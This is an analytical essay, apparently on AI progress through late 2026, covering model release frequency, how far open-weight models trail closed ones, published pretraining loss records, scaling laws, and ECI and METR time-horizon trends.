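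Price seems to have driven much of the switching in 2026. Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that use of open-weight models had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla said that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks, at as little as a fiftieth of the price. Customers who switch to save money push labs to release cheap small models, but give them little reason to rush out a slightly better flagship.

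Altman said later in December 2025 that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT's figures less than OpenAI had feared, Windows Central reported. This weakens Segreto's claim that a slow lab would lose its API revenue within a quarter, though ChatGPT's users and API customers are different groups. Labs still have much of the same incentive to release quickly, because they act on the fear of losing customers, and OpenAI had already put its advertising plans on hold.

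### Other reasons for shorter gaps

Competition can explain why a lab wants to release often, but the lab also needs an improvement worth releasing. OpenAI's many revisions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o had added little. Better post-training then let labs improve an existing model substantially within a few months. For instance, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July 2026. The two releases were fourteen weeks apart. A lab that had to pretrain a new base model each time could hardly have kept to that schedule, however strong the competition.

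Segreto thinks part of the speed-up came from a change labs could make only once, when they stopped holding improvements back for a yearly flagship and began selling them as they arrived. To halve the gap between releases again, they would need another source of speed, such as faster training or automated research.

AI may already have been speeding up the labs' research. In June 2026 Ethan Mollick argued that if AI could improve itself even slightly, the companies with that ability should release models and products more and more often. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts describes how it might work. Engineers use Claude Code and Codex, the two companies' coding agents, to write the software for training and testing the next model, so each release makes the next one quicker to build. By its count, Anthropic's yearly rate of major releases had roughly tripled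 and OpenAI's had more than doubled, though it adds that more money, better management or a decision to release more often could produce the same pattern.

The broader count of launches only partly supports Mollick. Anthropic went from a launch every 61 days in 2025 to one every 32 days in 2026, up to 13 August. OpenAI barely changed, from 41 days to 38, and Google slowed from 33 to 45. Meta and Moonshot also sped up. In Epoch AI's data, Meta went from one launch in 2025, Llama 4, to three between April and August 2026, and Moonshot went from two in 2025 to four by mid-July 2026. AI-assisted research might explain Anthropic's recent pace, but it less convincingly explains the increase between 2023 and 2025, when coding agents were weaker and much of the growth came from small models and revisions.

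Post-training therefore probably did the most to make frequent releases possible, while competition gave labs a reason to release models as soon as they could. The two effects are hard to separate because every major lab had strong rivals by the time reasoning models arrived, so there is no lab with the same methods but no rivals to compare them with.

### How far the followers trail

Some accounts exaggerate how quickly followers catch up. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* uses Claude Opus 4.6 as an example. Within a week of its release, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5, which many people on social media called a cheaper Opus. But GLM-5 scored 146.2 on the ECI, compared with 155.0 for Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's o3 had passed GLM-5's score ten months earlier. GLM-5 may have been closer to Opus for particular jobs, but it had not caught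 up in general.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

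These figures grow by a day each day until a better open model appears. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the delay was only 64 days. At release, it was 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. The best open models were about as close behind in 2024 as in late 2026, so the time a lab has before an open rival matches it shows no clear sign of having steadily shrunk.

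Other estimates put open models further behind. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months on the ECI since January 2026, with a gap of about 8 points. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a delay of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models may therefore look closer than they are on public tests, which developers can practise on. Raschka adds that the leading labs may have reached these scores even earlier with unreleased models.

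## Did larger pretraining runs stop paying off?

In 2024 and 2025, labs improved their models mainly through post-training. Sceptics such as Newport thought this was because larger pretraining runs no longer paid off, while Epoch AI thought post-training had become cheaper. Pretraining loss can help decide between these explanations because it is measured before any post-training. The labs kept most of their figures secret until November 2026, when OpenAI published its record. Anthropic followed in December.

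### What the scaling law predicts

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they found that a model's final loss closely followed a formula:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A/N^a is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra error from having limited training text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, at rates that depend on a and b. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because the next word is not always predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. The formula is often called the Chinchilla law, after the largest model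 in the study.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, its loss would be 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 2, which corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

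Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. The table shows the lowest loss the formula allows for a given amount of compute, assuming the best balance between parameters and text.

| Training compute (operations) | Predicted loss | Perplexity | Fall in loss from the row above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10²³ | 2.005 | 7.43 | – |
| 10²⁴ | 1.911 | 6.76 | 0.094 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.845 | 6.33 | 0.066 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.799 | 6.04 | 0.046 |
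| 10²⁷ | 1.767 | 5.85 | 0.032 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining gap between the loss and E, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the last. Halving the gap takes about 90 times as much compute. If a lab's improvements follow this table, its returns are diminishing as expected.

The exact numbers are uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 and got different constants, which imply that a tenfold increase removes about 34% of the gap. The original study also used models far smaller than GPT-4, so the lower rows of the table are extrapolations.

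A shortage of text would flatten the curve sooner. By the original constants, the best amount of text for a training run of 10²⁵ operations is about 14 trillion tokens. If a lab could not find any more, it could not get its loss below 1.775, however large it made its model. With enough new text, it could reach that loss with about 50 times as many operations. Sutskever described this problem when he said there was only one internet.

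The law would still hold in both cases. It fails only if a model's loss is higher than the formula predicts for its size and training text.

### GPT-4.5

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, it called the model its largest yet but did not publish the parameter count or training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so a tenfold increase would put GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10²⁶. With the Chinchilla scaling-law constants, that increase should lower the loss by only 0.04. Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, whose training cost it estimates at around $500 million.

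Three of the people who built GPT-4.5 discussed the project with Altman in a conversation OpenAI published in April 2025. They had started work about two years before the launch. The run needed more than one cluster of machines, and at that scale, rare hardware faults became common. Several bugs seemed unrelated until they found that a faulty summing function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, had caused most of them. They also thought data was replacing compute as the main limit on OpenAI's best models.

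The team judged its progress by loss more than by benchmarks. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* summarises the reasoning: a model that predicts unseen text well must have found structure in its training data, so even a small improvement in loss can change its behaviour a lot. For this, OpenAI needed test text that the model could not have memorised, and the best it found was its own private code. "We joke that a model is its monorepo loss," one of the team said, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the project. (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

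At launch, OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model it had released four weeks earlier.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

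GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests, with the largest gains in mathematics and factual knowledge. But o3-mini scored well above GPT-4.5 in mathematics and coding, and it was much cheaper. OpenAI charged API customers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $1.10 and $4.40 for o3-mini. Customers who mainly wanted help with code had little reason to pay for the larger model. These results help explain why, as *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* recounts, employees had told reporters in November 2024 that the labs' next models were falling short.

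Among models that answer directly, the larger run brought a clear gain. GPT-4.5 scored eight points higher on the ECI than the last GPT-4o of 2024, while twenty months of revisions to GPT-4 had added only three. But in April 2025, less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which scored about the same and cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. OpenAI announced the same day that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API because GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance at a much lower price. It did so on 14 July, 137 days after GPT-4.5 launched.

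The run may have been worth more to OpenAI than those 137 days suggest. Epoch AI points out that a lab can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 this way, some of the benefit went to later, cheaper models.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute

In Epoch AI's round numbers, the new reasoning methods cut the cost of reaching GPT-4.5's performance from $202 million to $22 million, with the whole saving in pretraining. (GPT-4.5's real cost was probably more than twice the first figure.)

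A lab with money to spend would put it into post-training first, even if pretraining worked as well as ever. Epoch AI thought that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. With the same starting budgets of $2 million for post-training and $200 million for pretraining, tripling post-training would cost an extra $4 million, and tripling pretraining an extra $400 million.

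But this doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning takes longer and costs more on a larger model, because the model has to attempt each task many times. Reinforcement learning also requires many experiments and good training tasks, which take time to prepare. OpenAI had little time, partly because many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably itself an attempt to build GPT-5.

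*Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicted that OpenAI would combine the two methods by making GPT-5 from GPT-4.5, or a new base model of similar size, with further training in reasoning. The group expected OpenAI to spend about $2 billion on 10²⁷ operations. If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, the actual number of operations was less than a fifth of that forecast.

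Other labs also held back from larger models, as Lee noted in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (2024). Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic said cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Compute for the largest runs grew about fivefold a year over the same period, but models such as Meta's Behemoth did not clearly beat smaller rivals.

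The scaling law helps explain why smaller models were attractive. Compared with the best-balanced model for 10²⁵ operations, a model a quarter of the size trained on four times as much text uses the same training compute, and its predicted loss is only 0.015 higher. But the smaller model needs about a quarter as much computation to write each token, which matters a lot to a company serving hundreds of millions of people. Epoch AI was unsure how much running costs influenced GPT-5, since OpenAI could also have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one.

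Epoch AI expected this period to be short because labs were increasing post-training compute so fast that it would soon cost about as much as pretraining, and the saving would disappear. In September 2025, it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless labs ran short of good text or reinforcement learning tasks.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI techniques mainly use the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict data. He wanted labs to compare their losses and use them in shared safety standards.

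In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 (about 2% a year in perplexity), and by 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026 (about 14%). By these lines, loss fell more in the nine months to November 2026 than in the previous three years.

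The second line is 7.1 times steeper than the first, but the ratio depends on how the trend is fitted. METR got ratios from about four to ten with other methods, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had only a slightly lower loss than GPT-4, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was the exception, and its loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the switch to reasoning models.

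GPT-4.5's result suggests that larger pretraining runs still worked. The model was much larger than its predecessors and had a lower loss, but most of that improvement disappeared when OpenAI returned to smaller models for GPT-5. The flat stretch is therefore largely due to OpenAI's choice of base models for its products. By the Chinchilla constants, a base model trained with three times GPT-4's compute should have a loss only 0.02 lower, so loss should stay nearly flat for a lab that barely increased its compute.

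OpenAI has not shown that GPT-4.5's loss was as low as the scaling law predicted. Mark Chen said the model had performed as projected, but the published chart plots loss against time. Raschka, who reads the record as proof that pretraining never plateaued, would like to see the same data plotted against training compute. A failure of the scaling law would then appear as points above the predicted curve.

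The flat stretch could also be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The new tokenizer produces fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If it cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model with a loss of 1.00 would score 1.05 without being any worse. At 0.022 a year, that increase would hide more than two years of progress. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this, which would make the gain from GPT-4 to later models look too small.

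Toby Ord raised a different doubt, that a test on code might exaggerate recent models' improvement because labs have trained them more heavily on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* checked this by measuring open-weight models' perplexity on web pages, code and other text, correcting for their different tokenizers. Perplexities on the different kinds of text were closely correlated, and the choice of text made little difference to the main finding. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, though OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small.

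### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it doesn't capture reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws at OpenAI, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

When METR added Anthropic's data to its analysis, it found, according to Techkoll, that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though the shift was less marked than OpenAI's. One reason is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies tested their models on different data, so the shapes of their loss curves can be compared, but the losses themselves can't be compared directly. If larger or better pretraining runs had stopped lowering loss across the industry, Anthropic's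 curve should have gone flat too.

Both companies' records show large gains from reinforcement learning without a better base model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (129 and 147 in the September 2026 ECI data). According to Techkoll, Kaplan also says that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability, as measured by the ECI, but hardly changed loss.

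Newport was right that OpenAI had shifted from pretraining to post-training, and its base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But the rise of about 20 points from GPT-4o to o3 suggests he was badly wrong to compare post-training to tuning a car.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

If a lab increases its compute by the same factor every year, the scaling law predicts that its loss will fall more slowly each year. OpenAI's loss instead fell faster each year, so something else must have changed.

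One explanation is that OpenAI was making up for earlier failures. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before 2026. If so, OpenAI's loss should have fallen quickly once it solved its problems, then more slowly as it caught up. Labs without such failures should show a steadier decline. Anthropic's curve partly fits, since its loss kept falling before 2026, but it also began falling faster that year, which OpenAI's problems can't explain. GPT-4.5 also complicates this explanation, because OpenAI did complete that larger run. The failures would have to be in later runs, or in turning such a large model into an affordable product.

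A second explanation is that OpenAI applied several research advances at once. According to gw, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as bringing together two years of research. That would cause a one-time drop in the loss a lab gets from a given amount of compute. The next two years' research would bring another large drop only if OpenAI again applied it all at once.

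Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give an idea of how much such research might help. They trained small models with combinations of public methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better models helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If these gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. Applying two years of research at once would then help as much as using about 3.5 times the compute. This is only a rough guide to what OpenAI might have gained, because Patel and Han's largest runs used about one two-millionth of GPT-4's compute, and the big labs have private methods.

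Another possible explanation is that OpenAI used much more compute. Suppose that compute alone determined the loss, and that the compute used to train OpenAI's base models had tripled over the two and a half years before the break. For loss to fall seven times as fast, compute would have to grow about 22-fold a year, or tenfold in nine months, and somewhat more than that because returns diminish. Such growth would be extraordinary for a lab already training the largest models it could, but it is more plausible for one that had kept its base models small while it built new data centres. If so, the new models should lie on the same curve of loss against compute as the old ones, and loss should keep falling quickly only while OpenAI can keep increasing its compute at this rate.

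Together, these explanations could account for the tenfold increase. If research contributed a factor of 3.5, OpenAI would need only about three times as much compute to supply the rest. gw similarly proposes that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used spare compute for a few larger runs in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining run behind GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so there was time for another run. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact.

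AI-assisted research is the explanation with the largest consequences. If AI was already helping researchers find better pretraining methods, every lab with strong coding agents should reach lower loss with the same compute. The improvement should also continue and perhaps speed up, since each better model would help build the next. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded from it that AI was already speeding up AI research much more than he had expected, and that its ability to do so was also improving faster than he had expected.

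AI assistance fits the timing of OpenAI's break less well, because the models released in February and March 2026 came from research and training that had started months earlier, when coding agents were much weaker. If AI assistance were the main cause, one might also expect a sharp break at Anthropic, the company METR had assessed, but Anthropic's curve bent less than OpenAI's. Anthropic may have used AI assistance mostly for reinforcement learning, which would not show up in loss. Pachocki seems to expect the greatest effect later. According to Lorica, he thinks AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

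Catching up and more compute therefore probably explain most of the first drop, and AI assistance may have contributed to the later ones. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate through 2027, a one-off recovery will look much less likely. Publishing loss against compute would help sooner, because it would show how much OpenAI gained from larger runs and how much from better methods.

### How much capability a lower loss brings

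Even if larger pretraining runs lower loss again, they are useful only if the finished models are more capable. Ivanov's study of open-weight models gives the best available estimate of how much of their progress came with lower loss. It covers 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss.

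Among models whose base models had the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points for each year later they were released. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. So about half of the progress (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in loss. The other half coincided with better base models. The split was less even at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when loss hardly changed.

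Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Developers of open-weight models can train on the outputs of stronger closed ones, which may account for some of the gain at a fixed loss. If so, a frontier lab, with no stronger model to copy, might get less improvement from post-training alone.

Oddly, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index sped up when OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026. The ECI had sped up earlier, when the first reasoning models came out in autumn 2024 and OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In a research note on 5 December 2026, described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer. A model that makes better use of extra tokens can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model hardly improves. METR stresses that this is a hypothesis and that the note has had less review than its reports.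 If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 came mainly from models learning to use long answers, while stronger base models contributed more in 2026, and the ECI rose steadily through the change.

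## Did capability rise faster or slower from year to year?

OpenAI's base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but finished models across the field improved a great deal. The table shows how much the finished models' ECI scores and time horizons improved each year. The ECI scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, and the time horizons come from METR's original estimates, which cover models released up to November 2025.

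| | Best ECI score | Gain in the year | Longest time horizon | Increase in the year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| End of 2023 | 126.2 | – | 8.6 minutes | – |
| End of 2024 | 142.7 | 16.5 | 39 minutes | 4.6-fold |
| End of 2025 | 155.1 | 12.4 | 4.8 hours | 7.4-fold |

Models improved more in 2024 by the ECI but more in 2025 by the time horizon, and a single release could reverse either ranking. If OpenAI had released o1 to the API in January 2025 instead of on 17 December 2024, the ECI gains would have been 10.5 points in 2024 and 18.4 in 2025. The last time horizon in the table, for Claude Opus 4.5, has a very wide error margin. Without that model, the longest horizon at the end of 2025 would have been 2.7 hours, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the year's increase would have been 4.1-fold, slightly less than in 2024.

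Calendar years are too coarse to settle the question, so researchers fit trend lines to the whole record.

### A bend in the ECI trend

For its first analysis, Epoch AI started with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It loosened its usual rules to include older models with as few as three benchmark scores, then kept only the 17 models that had set a new record. It compared a single straight line with a line that could bend once, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The line fit best with a bend on 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

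A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, standard criteria that penalise extra flexibility. It repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamplings of the records. The bent line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. The plausible range for the later rate was wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate.

The earlier rate also averages over a very uneven period. In this data, GPT-4 scored 22 points more than Gopher, which DeepMind had described 15 months earlier. That is about 17 points a year, as fast as anything since 2024. The next record, by Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year after GPT-4 and was less than one point higher. So the overall pattern looks more like fast progress with a year's pause after GPT-4 than slow progress that later sped up. The early scores are too uncertain to be sure of this.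 Gopher's could be anywhere from 82 to 110, and Epoch AI advises caution with everything before 2023.

### Eight curves and four measures

The first analysis compared the bent line only with a straight one, and a curve that steepened gradually might have fitted just as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight shapes. One was a straight line, another was a line that could bend once, and a third was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five curved upwards at different rates, the most extreme being a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date.

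Epoch AI fitted these curves to the ECI, to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, to a mathematics index that it built from several tests, and to an index based on WeirdML. To test how well each curve predicted later results, it fitted the curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a fairer test than fitting each curve to all the data at once, because a flexible curve can closely fit noise in past data and still predict badly.

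Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend upward also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate or tell whether the change was sudden or gradual. The two-line fit also benefited from hindsight, because someone forecasting in early 2024 would not have known to give reasoning models their own line.

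The WeirdML index showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted it best. One possible reason is that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that labs had not trained for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the two ECI lines using 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 record-setting non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rose by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. When OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. By the time GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, the difference had grown to eight points.

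### Keeping release cadence out of the trend

More frequent releases can make progress look faster when it isn't. Suppose the labs' technology improves by a steady 12 points a year, starting from zero. They release one model on the last day of the first year, then one at the end of every month in the second. An analyst who tracks the best score released so far will find an average of 0 in the first year and 17.5 in the second. The technology's average level rose by only 12 points, from 6 to 18.

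To avoid this, Epoch AI draws a straight line from each record to the next and uses the line to assign a score to each day. In the example, the score then rises 12 points in each year. Epoch AI also measures prediction errors day by day, so a month with five releases counts no more than a month with none.

It repeated the study with three other versions of the data. One contained only record-setting models, another contained the numbered flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the third carried each record forward, as in the example. All four versions led to the same broad conclusions, so the faster trend does not come from labs splitting the same progress into smaller releases.

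### The time horizon

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR reports that an exponential curve fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected an S-shaped curve, which would eventually flatten, because the data did not show where the flattening would begin.

METR suspected even then that progress had sped up in 2024, but it had few models to go on. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of three to four months for recent models, depending on the years included. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that these measurements show the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows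 tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

Epoch AI found a smaller change in METR's data up to late 2025. The line it fitted bends in October 2024 and is 40% steeper after that.

Measurements of individual models became less reliable as the models improved. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. That month it estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed, rather than measured, how long people would need for them.

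Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance of exceeding 40. Extending the 2019 to 2025 trend would have given a little under 20 hours. By November, Faisal reports, GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. Progress was clearly faster than the trend, although the new tasks make the comparison inexact.

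ErnestScribbler found the doubling time robust to most errors in the human completion times, but could not test whether METR had hired more skilled people for its harder tasks. If it had, the human times for those tasks would be too short, which would make the newest models' time horizons too short and the growth look slower than it was.

### Whether a point is always worth the same

The essay *General capability* argues that no measure of AI has a unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same size at any temperature, because a small step on a benchmark can correspond to a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Scores can still rank models, but they can't establish how much better one is than another. If so, nobody can say whether progress is linear or accelerating without first choosing a scale.

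This is a serious problem for Epoch AI's two ECI lines, because they cover different parts of the scale. Record scores run from 126 to 138 among older models and from 137 to 162 among reasoning models. If a point in the upper range represented less than half as much improvement as a point in the lower range, the speed-up would disappear. The ECI's formula is based on the assumption that this isn't so, and can't be used to prove it.

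The time horizon also shows progress speeding up, but by much less than the ECI does. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet came 15 months after GPT-4, and GPT-5 came just under 14 months after that. The ECI rose 3 points a year in the first period and 18 in the second, a sixfold speed-up. The time horizon doubled every 8.5 months in the first period and every 4.7 in the second, a speed-up of less than twofold. The two estimates of the speed-up differ so much that only its direction deserves much confidence.

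The time horizon is also an uneven scale, since Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. The best models' horizons rose through that range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. Some of their apparent progress in those 19 months therefore required little improvement in capability. Above 30 minutes, tasks did get harder with each doubling in length, yet models' horizons kept doubling at least as fast. Correcting for this would make the later speed-up look larger.

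### When the speed-up began

Epoch AI gives three different dates for the change. The bent line for ECI changes slope in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The bent line for the time horizon changes slope in October, and the two-line version is set to start in September.

One reason is that the two halves of the bent line have to meet, so the line cannot jump. To get from GPT-4o in May to o1 in December, it has to start climbing before the jump. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the April date is only the best guess.

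Other evidence also suggests that the pace changed before September. The record score among models without long reasoning rose from 126.5, for Claude 3 Opus, to 137.6, for GPT-4.5, in almost exactly one year. That gain of 11 points compares with 0.3 in the year before Claude 3 Opus. The average of 6 points a year for these models thus combines a year of almost no improvement with a year of improvement nearly as fast as the reasoning models' trend.

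This makes it harder to credit reasoning models with the whole speed-up. Epoch AI acknowledges that the division isn't clean. Within the same few months, labs began doing more reinforcement learning, using more computation for each answer and training models to write out their reasoning. Some may have used reinforcement learning for coding before they sold anything called a reasoning model. A trend built on records also misses how quickly rivals improved during most of GPT-4's first year, when none of them beat its record.

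### Mathematics, programming and everything else

The ECI, the time horizon and Epoch AI's mathematics index all lean towards mathematics and programming. Computers can check most answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and the labs worked hard on them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create the first 300 problems of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, and has the solutions to most of them. Gains on the test by OpenAI's models are therefore weaker evidence than gains on a test that no lab has seen. FrontierMath is part of both the ECI and the mathematics index. But the arrangement can't explain the faster trend in METR's time horizon, which doesn't use FrontierMath.

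METR measured time horizons in other domains and found similar exponential growth, though from very different starting points. This suggests that the trend is not confined to programming. It doesn't remove the objection, since growth can be exponential in many fields without having sped up in all of them.

In METR's November 2026 update, models did badly on work that calls for judgement. They failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended work. The results show a gap between kinds of work in 2026 but can't show whether it was growing, because METR had not given earlier models the same tasks.

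Data from inside the labs bears more directly on speed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with figures OpenAI and Google published on how well AI did their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon implied by benchmarks was 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. Four months at one company is a short record, and staff may have given newer models harder work, but this is still the best sign so far that the fast trend overstates progress on messy tasks.

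### A temporary boost from reinforcement learning

There is a good argument that the speed-up, even if it was real, could not last. Labs had been spending only about a hundredth as much on post-training as on pretraining, so a tenfold increase cost them little. A second tenfold increase would make the two stages cost about the same, and after that post-training could grow only about as fast as a lab's total spending. If cheap increases in reinforcement learning caused the fast progress of 2024 and 2025, the time horizon should have gone back to doubling about every seven months in 2026 or 2027.

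Such a slowdown would not undo the gains. After two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven, models' horizons are roughly ten times longer than they would otherwise have been.

The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is about as short as its January estimate. On the ECI, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on 9 June, and no model set a record for the rest of the summer. By 1 September the top score was almost three points below Epoch AI's reasoning line, but still within the line's 90% prediction range. GPT-6 Astra then scored 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The line predicts about 168 for Fable 5.2's release date, with a range from 164 to 174.

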